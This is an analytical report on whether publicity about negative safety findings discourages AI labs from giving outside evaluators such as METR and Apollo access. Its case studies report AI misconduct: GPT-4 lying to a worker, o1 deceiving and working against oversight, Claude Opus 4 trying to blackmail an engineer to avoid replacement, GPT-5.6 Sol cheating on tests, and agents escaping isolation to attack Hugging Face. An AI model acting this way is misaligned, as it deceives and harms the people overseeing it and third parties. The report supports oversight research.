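# Whether publicity about failed safety tests discourages AI labs from granting access to outside evaluators

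## Why labs let outsiders test their models, and how publicity could change that

In third-party evaluation, outsiders test an AI company's models or examine its safety practices. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evaluators are mostly small non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone can try a model that is already on sale, but evaluators need the lab's permission to test one before its release. Labs mostly decide for themselves whether to grant this pre-deployment access.

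The deterrence claim is that, under that arrangement, labs may become less willing to let evaluators in if evaluators publish negative findings and the press reports them. Negative findings are test results that reflect badly on a model or on the lab's safety practices. If the claim is true, there is a case for keeping some findings quiet, at least for a while, so that testing can go on. Otherwise, secrecy deprives the public of information without protecting evaluators' access.

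### What evaluators do and what they need

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups outside evaluations by purpose. An evaluator may check tests the lab has already run, either by repeating them or by reviewing their design and the reasoning that leads from the results to a release decision. It may also use its own methods, such as trying to get past the model's safeguards, or provide expertise the lab lacks, for example in biology. Publicity matters more for some of these purposes than for others. A lab can benefit from a biologist's help even if nothing is published, but if it wants outsiders to believe its safety claims, they need to hear what the evaluator concluded.

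How much an evaluator can find out depends on what the lab hands over. Two papers from January 2026 catalogue the possibilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cover access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add access to the company as an organisation, down to its records of decisions and interviews with its staff. The main items are these:

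| What the lab provides | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| An interface for sending prompts and reading answers ("black-box" access) | Look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| A version of the model without safeguards | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse |
| The model's raw reasoning, which is the text it produces before it answers | Tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real inability |
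| Some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or the ability to train it further ("grey-box" access) | Estimate abilities from fewer samples, and bring out behaviour that prompts alone miss |
| All of the model's internals ("white-box" access) | Search inside the model for abilities that never show in its answers |
| Internal documents, such as test results and incident reports | Compare the lab's public claims with what it did |
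| Interviews with staff | Learn how the lab makes decisions in practice |

Researchers define the labels in the table differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning and model versions without safeguards as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues count raw reasoning as grey-box access and put versions without safeguards in a separate class for resources outside the model itself. A lab that announces "black-box access" has therefore told the public little about what it shared, and finding out whether access has shrunk over time requires comparing lists of the items provided.

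Most evaluators get little more than the interface. As of January 2026, the deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of gave evaluators at most an interface, some internal documents, the model's raw reasoning, model versions without safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the lab. Evaluators also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

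Some evaluators have since had more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examining the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot.

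Labs can grant or refuse nearly all of this access. They control the servers that hold their unreleased models and the documents about them. They have few legal duties to let outsiders in. The European code, for instance, calls for outside evaluation, but labs choose whether to sign it. The lab's consent matters even for models on public sale. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that none gave comprehensive protection to outsiders who test models in good faith. The terms of service of leading companies forbade much of this research, so anyone who carried it out risked a ban or a lawsuit.

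### Reasons to agree and reasons to refuse

The most obvious reason for a lab to allow outside testing is that an outsider may find a fault while it is still easy to fix. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then dealt with before launch. A good result can also benefit the lab financially. Businesses and government agencies that cannot test a model themselves may trust an outside evaluator's results, insurers may offer better terms, and a record of outside review may help the lab in court. A lab that expects regulation can use voluntary tests as practice for compulsory ones.

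Labs also face some pressure from rivals. After Anthropic pledged to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with some of the access its staff have, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised the same. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing it to act.

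But outside testing has drawbacks for the lab whatever the test finds. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited engagement, lasting several weeks to a few months, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more, with "very high uncertainty" about both figures. The lab's engineers have to set up secure access and answer questions, often just before a launch, and a long test can delay the launch. Deep access also puts secrets at risk. An evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its next-word probabilities, and an evaluator who serves several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Leaked notes on how to get past a safeguard would help attackers.

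Damage to reputation and legal exposure should be considered separately because they depend on who learns of the result. Charnock and colleagues mention only in passing that a lab's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. An evaluator's written warning could also surface years later in a lawsuit as proof that the lab knew of a fault. These are the risks that publicity can increase. A lab that turns an evaluator away to protect its secrets or save its engineers' time would have done so even if the results were kept completely confidential, so a refusal alone is not evidence that publicity deterred it.

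Charnock and colleagues think that labs can probably manage the security and staffing problems. They add that labs often agree to tests that no law requires, which suggests to them that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. But this reasoning applies only to the labs that agreed. Most attempts to infer labs' motives from past tests have the same selection effect, because outsiders observe only the labs that consented to testing. The Stanford brief is more pessimistic, stating that few companies help outside researchers "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". Its review of company policies is good evidence that the restrictions exist, but much weaker evidence of the reasons for them.

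### The deterrence claim, premise by premise

For publicity to reduce access in the way the claim supposes, all of the following have to hold:

1. The lab is free to say no. This is true of most access today, and it stops being true wherever a law or a binding promise removes the choice.
2. The lab cannot rule out a bad result in advance. Labs run their own tests first and have some idea of what an evaluator will see, but part of the purpose of an outside test is to find what the lab missed.
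3. The evaluator will probably publish a bad result, and the lab cannot stop it. This depends on the contract between them, and contracts differ.
4. Publication costs the lab something that it would otherwise have kept. If users would have discovered the same fault a month after release, the evaluator has only brought the embarrassment forward.
5. The people who decide about access foresee this loss and put it down to having let the evaluator in. They might equally conclude from an embarrassing report that they should fix faults sooner.
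6. The expected loss is large enough to outweigh what the lab gains from testing, plus whatever it would lose by refusing.

The first two are hard to dispute. The disagreement is over how much publication harms a lab beyond what it would have lost anyway, and whether that extra harm is enough to change a decision. Brundage and colleagues come close to the deterrence claim when they warn that public reporting of safety incidents can lead to a media backlash, which could tempt labs to obscure information and evaluators to soften their conclusions. They present this pressure as plausible but do not try to measure it.

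### The decision as an inequality

A lab that weighs these considerations will grant access if

B − F − (p × q × L) > −R

where B is the benefit of testing, F is its fixed cost, p is the chance of a negative finding, q is the chance that the evaluator publishes such a finding, L is the loss to the lab if that happens, and R is the loss from being seen to refuse. If nobody can see the refusal, R is zero.

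In an invented example, testing brings a lab a benefit of $10 million at a fixed cost of $4 million. There is a 50% chance of a negative finding and a 60% chance that the evaluator publishes it, in which case the lab loses $30 million. The expected loss from publicity is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × $30 million = $9 million. A visible refusal would cost the lab $5 million.

| | Refusal visible | Refusal hidden |
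|---|---|---|
| Value of granting access | 10 − 4 − 9 = −3 | 10 − 4 − 9 = −3 |
| Value of refusing | −5 | 0 |
| What the lab does | Grants access | Refuses |

The test is equally unattractive in both columns. What differs is the price of avoiding it.

If L was originally 15 and press interest doubled it to 30, the expected loss from publicity was originally only 4.5, access was worth 1.5, and the lab would have agreed in either column. The doubling changes the decision only where refusals are hidden. On these figures, a lab that can refuse unseen does so once L passes 20, whereas a lab whose refusal would be visible keeps granting access until L reaches about 37. Press interest might also raise R, since reporters who cover bad results may start asking which labs turned evaluators away.

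Publication terms affect the value of access through q and L. A veto, a lab's contractual power to stop an evaluator's report from appearing, can reduce q to zero, which makes access worth 6. But a veto also lowers B, because part of the benefit of testing is credibility, and a report that the lab could have suppressed gives it less credibility. If B falls by half, access is worth only 1. An embargo, an agreed period during which the evaluator may not publish, doesn't change q but lowers L if the lab uses the time to repair the fault.

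The inequality is crude in two ways that matter. It treats B and p as unrelated, although a lab with a faulty model has more to lose from a test and more to gain from finding the fault early. It also counts the whole loss in L, which should include only the loss that testing adds. If there was a 40% chance that the fault would have become public after release anyway and harmed the lab's reputation as much, L falls from 30 to 18, and the lab agrees to testing even if it could refuse without anyone knowing.

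Labs also differ in how likely they are to fail. If p is 0.2 instead of 0.5 in the original example, access is worth 2.4 even when refusals are hidden. So when refusals are hidden, the labs most likely to fail are also the most likely to drop out, and the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

### When outsiders read silence as bad news

Economists have an old argument that this kind of hiding should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made it separately in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and product quality and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller has the information.

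Suppose five labs have models that would score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a safety test. If none of them reveals its score, outsiders can only assume the average for each, which is 30. The labs with 40 and 50 gain by revealing their scores, so they do. The average among the silent labs is now 20, which gives the lab with 30 a reason to reveal its score. That leaves 10 and 20, with an average of 15, so the lab with 20 reveals its score too. Only the lab with 10 stays silent, and outsiders can infer that its score is the lowest.

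If AI testing worked like this, refusing access would damage a lab about as much as failing a test. R would be large even if nobody organised a penalty, and publicity would deter hardly any labs. But the argument depends on outsiders knowing that a silent lab had something it could have revealed. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that when outsiders don't know this, silence can have an innocent explanation, so those hiding bad news can pass for those with nothing to report.

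Suppose there are two labs at each of the same five scores, and an evaluator offers to test only one of each pair. The five labs without an offer have no choice but to stay silent, and their scores average 30. Among the five with an offer, those with 30, 40 and 50 reveal their scores, while those with 10 and 20 join the silent group, which then averages about 26. Outsiders who know all this still cannot tell the silent labs apart, so they estimate each one's score at about 26. That is higher than the real scores of the two labs that had offers and stayed silent, so neither has any reason to reveal its score.

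AI testing resembles this second case more than the first. METR (2026) says that when a model is not yet public, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss the work by codename. This protects the labs' secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing who asked whom. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, that contract terms rarely become public, and that evaluators with limited staff choose which models to work on. A system card, the report on tests and risks that a lab publishes with a model, may therefore name no evaluator because the lab refused one, because it used one in confidence, or because no evaluator had time to take the job.

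This case differs from the 1981 argument in two other ways. Testing is not free, so even a good lab has a legitimate reason to decline. A lab also has to decide whether to grant access before it knows the evaluator's result, based only on its own tests.

Public promises make it easier to notice when a lab refuses access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that by September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Because Altman had pledged employee-level access, Mowshowitz could complain that OpenAI's November agreements fell short of it.

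### Four ways a lab or an evaluator might respond

People usually think of labs responding to publicity by refusing access, but publicity could also change labs' relationship with evaluators in other ways, and each would leave different evidence.

A lab might respond to bad publicity by ending an evaluator's access. The best evidence would be a lab that gave an evaluator pre-deployment access, suffered bad publicity from a published finding, and then released its next comparable model without that evaluator. One side would have to confirm that the evaluator had been willing to do the work, since it might have been too busy. It would also help to know whether labs without bad publicity cut back on outside testing at the same time. Instead of ending outside testing, a lab could replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one and still have testing to report in its system card.

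A lab might also keep the evaluator but narrow the work, by allowing fewer days, withholding the model's raw reasoning or declining to share documents. Researchers could detect this by comparing, item by item, what the same lab gave the same evaluator for successive models. This would be much easier if evaluators routinely published lists of what they were given. AEF-1, a new standard from a group of evaluators, calls for disclosure of who carried out the evaluation, its scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. Even a clear reduction in access would not by itself show that publicity was the cause, since a rushed launch can also shorten tests.

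Stricter publication terms are harder to observe because they are in private contracts. A lab might ask for a veto, a longer embargo, or a redaction right, which would let it remove certain information from a report before publication. The most useful public evidence of these terms is in the notes that evaluators attach to their reports. METR states at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. A single note records the terms at only one moment. Evidence of deterrence would be a change in terms between the same two parties after a damaging publication, ideally with one of them explaining why.

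The remaining possibility is that, without any action by the lab, evaluators soften their reports on one model because they want to test the next. Brundage and colleagues consider this pressure real, because future access depends on good relations with the labs. Evaluators that take no money from labs still face some of it. METR is funded by donations, but labs give it access to models and free use of them, and it could not do its present work without the access. Evidence of softening might come from early drafts, former staff, or differences in tone between two evaluators' reports of similar results on the same model, if only one evaluator depends on the lab's goodwill.

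Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can interpret it themselves. Labs would then find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators, and readers could more easily spot a mild summary of alarming data. Cotra acknowledges that trade secrets limit how much evaluators can publish.

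Softened findings also make it harder to tell whether publicity deters labs from granting access. Evaluators who hold back to keep their access will tend to keep it, so a record of labs that kept cooperating after publication will seem to show that publicity doesn't deter them. That record counts against deterrence only to the extent that the published findings were as blunt as the evidence warranted.

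## Four published findings and what access followed, 2023 to June 2026

Between March 2023 and June 2026, at least four negative findings about unreleased models made the news. METR made two, the earlier under its former name, ARC Evals. The other two came from Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people. OpenAI built three of the models and Anthropic built one. If publicity simply made labs less willing to grant access, these evaluators should have had less access, or none, to the same lab's later models.

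### GPT-4 and the gap that followed

In early 2023 ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help, and concluded that it could not. During one exercise, however, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI published the episode first, on March 14, in the model's system card, and ARC Evals posted its own account on March 17. News outlets around the world gave the lie far more attention than the reassuring conclusion.

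METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its model evaluations. After GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, the next entry is GPT-4o in August 2024, when that model had been public for almost three months. The first report after March 2023 that was clearly based on pre-deployment access covered o1-preview, in September 2024. METR had access to that model for six days before its tests ended.

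The burst of bad press may not explain the nearly 17 months without a joint evaluation that followed, because hardly any lab was using outside evaluators to test for dangerous abilities, according to an inventory of labs' public statements posted in 2024. METR seemed to have had no special access to anyone's models since its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The only recent pre-deployment access listed in the inventory was the minimal access Google DeepMind gave the British government's institute. Labs did hire outside experts to look for harmful behaviour by hand, typically for about ten hours each. Google had also let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks with its safety filters turned down or off, a case the inventory at first missed.

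The lapse at Anthropic is hard to blame on publicity. METR's access stopped there too, even though ARC Evals' test of Claude had produced no scandal. Anthropic might have drawn a lesson from OpenAI's experience, but the explanations people gave at the time were practical. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. A person who had worked on the evaluators' side blamed Anthropic's overhaul of its deployment systems and the constant turnover of contacts at both organisations. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone from one of the labs reportedly considered outside evaluators slow, and worse than the lab's own staff at drawing out a model's abilities.

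Some of this evidence is second-hand, and a lab that feared for its reputation would have good reason to offer a technical excuse. One participant in the discussion of the inventory thought access was easy to arrange once the systems were in place, provided the lab trusted the evaluator not to leak information or damage its reputation without good cause. Still, none of these people mentioned the CAPTCHA story. Hurried release schedules don't explain the gap well either, because it lasted through quiet months too. The most likely explanation is that outside testing was troublesome to set up and nobody was insisting on it.

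### Apollo's findings on o1 and Claude Opus 4

In December 2024 Apollo reported that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, sometimes deceived people and worked against oversight in tests when this served a goal it had been given. OpenAI summarised the result in o1's system card, and Apollo published its full report at the same time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the report among works that the company reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication, and explains that evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish.

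Headlines focused on OpenAI's o1, but models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had behaved similarly, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). This similarity probably limited the harm to OpenAI, since no lab loses much ground to its rivals when a finding covers most of the industry.

Apollo Research later tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 before their release, and a joint project between the two organisations gave Apollo deeper access than an ordinary evaluation. The researchers could edit o3's reasoning, adding or removing remarks about being tested, to see whether its behaviour changed. Apollo found that the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed the remarks.

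Apollo's more recent access has been less consistent. It could read the reasoning of GPT-5.5 but not of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), even though METR received Sol's raw reasoning. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way, because the testing period was so short and the model often remarked on being tested.

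The restrictions did narrow Apollo's access, at least compared with the joint project. The o1 report is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI deepened Apollo's access in the year after that report and the restrictions came about 18 months later. By 2026 OpenAI was even using Apollo's bad results about older models, which can help to sell newer ones. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test in which the new model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

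Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, publicly or internally, because the model deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 in the system card for the released version, which it said no longer had the underlying fault. The press reported the advice, along with a more striking result from Anthropic's own tests, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

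Anthropic invited Apollo back four months later to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gave it less than a week. The British institute, which had made no comparable criticism, had equally little time, and Anthropic acknowledged giving "fairly short notice". Months before Apollo's advice, METR had already done most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week.

Anthropic gave Apollo two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, ahead of the model's launch on February 5. This time Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. If Anthropic had not explained this in its system card, outsiders could easily have mistaken the missing assessment for a refusal by the lab.

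### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. OpenAI released Sol to the public about two weeks after the report.

METR's main measurement, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails half the time, depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were left out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It also cautioned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model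 cheats.

Reporters covered the result very differently. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explained the measurement problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* opened by saying that the model "cheats a lot". In China, Sina's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) described it the next day as a cheating scandal at OpenAI and asked whether AI had learned to lie to people systematically.

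Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits OpenAI with describing similar misconduct in its own system card. OpenAI had rerun coding tasks from its employees and found that in about one in 400, Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. METR's report therefore added to embarrassment that OpenAI's own disclosure had partly caused.

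OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6 Astra, and METR appears to have published no evaluation of it. Neither METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications that runs to early November 2026, nor its separate list of model evaluations includes one. Of the four cases, this comes closest to what deterrence would look like, with an evaluator embarrassing a lab and then missing from the lab's next comparable launch.

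The pattern is weaker than it looks, because it is normal for METR to miss a launch. It also lists nothing for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, before the cheating report, and nothing for any Anthropic model between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5, a span of well over a year. METR also kept working with OpenAI. In October 2026 it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which it and another organisation, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses. OpenAI had also tightened its controls on training and testing before Astra's release because of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither METR nor OpenAI has said publicly whether METR asked to test Astra or whether OpenAI offered.

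| Finding | Who published it first | Coverage | Same evaluator's later access at that lab | Time and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 lied to a worker (ARC Evals, March 2023) | OpenAI, three days before ARC Evals | Worldwide, mostly about the lie | GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024, then six more models by November 2025 | From 6 days (o1-preview) to 3 weeks (GPT-5); OpenAI approves publications |
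| o1 deceived people in tests (Apollo, December 2024) | OpenAI and Apollo together | Wide, mostly about o1 although other labs' models did the same | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and a joint project | 3 days for GPT-6 Astra; OpenAI approves publications |
| Advice not to release an early Claude Opus 4 (Apollo, May 2025) | Anthropic | Wide, alongside the blackmail result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than a week for Sonnet 4.5; Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally; publication terms not public |
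| Record cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, June 2026) | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Technology press in several countries | No published test of GPT-6 Astra; work on OpenAI's internal monitoring | 3 weeks on the monitoring |

### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days for safety tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch.

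The Financial Times's sources blamed competition, and they also said OpenAI had cut testing time for its own staff as well as for outsiders. This supports their explanation, because a lab worried about bad publicity would have had no reason to hurry its own employees, who cannot publish without permission.

Figures on individual models show no steady decline in access. The table below relies mostly on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it. The last two rows come from OpenAI and from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks.

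| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo and the British institute | Less than 1 week |
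| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | British institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | British institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew during 2025, the year of the complaints about short tests. The two are compatible, because the Financial Times was comparing 2025 with the months that OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, and METR may have fared better than other testers. The compilation also omits tests of undisclosed length, which could include the shortest ones. Within these figures, though, an evaluator's time depends more on the lab and the launch than on whether the evaluator had recently embarrassed a lab. Release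 schedules explain the short tests of 2025 better than publicity does.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra produced a bad result that did OpenAI little harm. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one class of dangerous request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in that test. OpenAI had already fixed the fault when SecureBio published this account on December 2, two weeks after the release, so readers learned of the problem and the fix together.

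### Companies' response to public grades

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a longer record of how companies react to public criticism, though it doesn't measure access for evaluators. Its researchers publish a score from 0 to 100 for each AI company, based on how much the company discloses about its models.

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers graded ten companies from public information, and the mean score was 37. For the May 2024 edition, they asked 19 companies for reports on their own practices. Fourteen agreed, including Amazon, even though it had come last in 2023 with a score of 12. The mean rose to 58. In December 2025, the researchers graded 13 companies, and the mean fell to about 40. Only around half of the 13 had submitted a report, and the researchers gathered information on the rest themselves.

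Much of the rise and fall in the averages comes from the method rather than from companies cooperating once and then changing their minds. The 2024 average covers only companies that volunteered, which are probably the more open ones. The 2023 and 2025 averages include companies that submitted nothing, and are almost the same. In 2025 the researchers also introduced new criteria and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

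The fall in participation is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on how anyone scored the answers. But fear of a bad grade doesn't explain it well. In 2025 companies that didn't answer the researchers were graded anyway, probably lower than if they had answered, and about half of the companies still didn't answer. It seems more likely that they didn't want to fill in a long questionnaire or didn't care about the result. The Stanford team noticed that the largest American developers ranked in the middle, and suggested that companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. On that reading, publicity leads the worst performers to improve slightly and has no effect on the others.

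### Why continued access does not refute the deterrence claim

METR and Apollo kept working with the labs they had embarrassed, which counts against the idea that a single bad report ends a relationship. It is much weaker evidence that publicity doesn't discourage access in general, partly because no evaluator in the four cases published against the lab's wishes. Anthropic published Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI was the first to report the GPT-4 finding. OpenAI also approved METR's post on Sol and had reviewed Apollo's report on o1. These cases mostly show how labs react to publicity they have accepted. A lab could accept such publicity and still refuse access to any evaluator who insisted on publishing freely.

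Such refusals would be hard to detect. METR states that the companies were not involved in its reports on DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, but an outsider cannot tell whether they declined or METR never asked. Changes in terms are also hard to detect. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 class the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator whose publication rights shrank after a critical report might be unable to say so.

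The evaluators may also have kept their access by criticizing gently. Transformer remarked that METR used a good part of its short summary on Sol to reassure readers about OpenAI. METR argued that Sol's misconduct was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and disclosed it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because the model could have learned to hide them.

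Transformer pointed to an Apollo result that complicates this. Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 had, which could mean that it was less aware of tests or better at not mentioning them. What Apollo based this comparison on is unclear, since OpenAI later said that Apollo could not see Sol's reasoning. METR's reassurance may have been sincere, and its reasoning is respectable, but readers can't know whether an evaluator with nothing to lose would have written the same summary. Apollo's advice not to release Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that a lab will tolerate bluntness, because an evaluator can hardly give harsher advice. But Apollo gave that advice in private, and Anthropic made the decision to publish it.

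Labs also had more reasons to accept testing in 2026 than in 2023. Apollo Research lists the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that now depend on sound evaluations. Companies had also joined voluntary schemes. The four labs in METR's pilot on internal AI agents gave METR more access to non-public information and "more editorial independence" than it had in earlier work. These changes give labs more to gain from being tested and more to lose from being seen to refuse, so a lab could fear bad press more than it did in 2023 and still let more evaluators in. Access has grown since the GPT-4 episode, but publicity may have had no effect on labs, or it may have kept access from growing more.

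## OpenAI and METR after the Hugging Face incident

Less than two weeks after METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a much bigger embarrassment. In July 2026 it was running an internal test of how well AI agents could attack software. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on Sol.

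Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone knew who was behind it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. It also announced that METR would assess the models' behavior.

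The worst of the embarrassment therefore came before the evaluator arrived. In the earlier inequality, L was fairly small because an outside report could add only a limited amount to what people already knew. R was large because OpenAI had publicly named METR, and reporters would have noticed if the investigation never took place.

### What METR asked for and what it got

In late July, shortly before its staff arrived at OpenAI, METR described what it thought a proper investigation should involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. The table compares the proposal with the access described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26.

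| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards, but not the research model behind about 95% of the activity |
| Complete records of the agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board from July 7 to 13 |
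| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR's proposal had also allowed for narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly, and this investigation was one of them.

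Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and supplied far more transcripts than the roughly 285 it had provided over the first two visits.

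Criticism therefore led OpenAI to grant more access, at least while the criticism was confined to drafts that no reporter had seen. METR was going to publish the limitations of its data, and OpenAI could remove some of them by providing more data. OpenAI may also have wanted an accurate account, since its own investigation was still under way and drew on METR's findings.

OpenAI was less flexible about the subject matter. It defined the relevant dates as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigators had seven questions to answer, on topics such as which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they tried to conceal their actions. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the planned repairs would be effective. The scope also excluded the unauthorised message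 boards that OpenAI's models had been setting up since at least May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face.

METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. It needed the credits to run AI agents, which did much of the reading because the transcripts were too long for three people. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of the analysis themselves.

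OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything in the report came from OpenAI's private records, so full use of this power could have left little to publish. OpenAI redacted less than it could have. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

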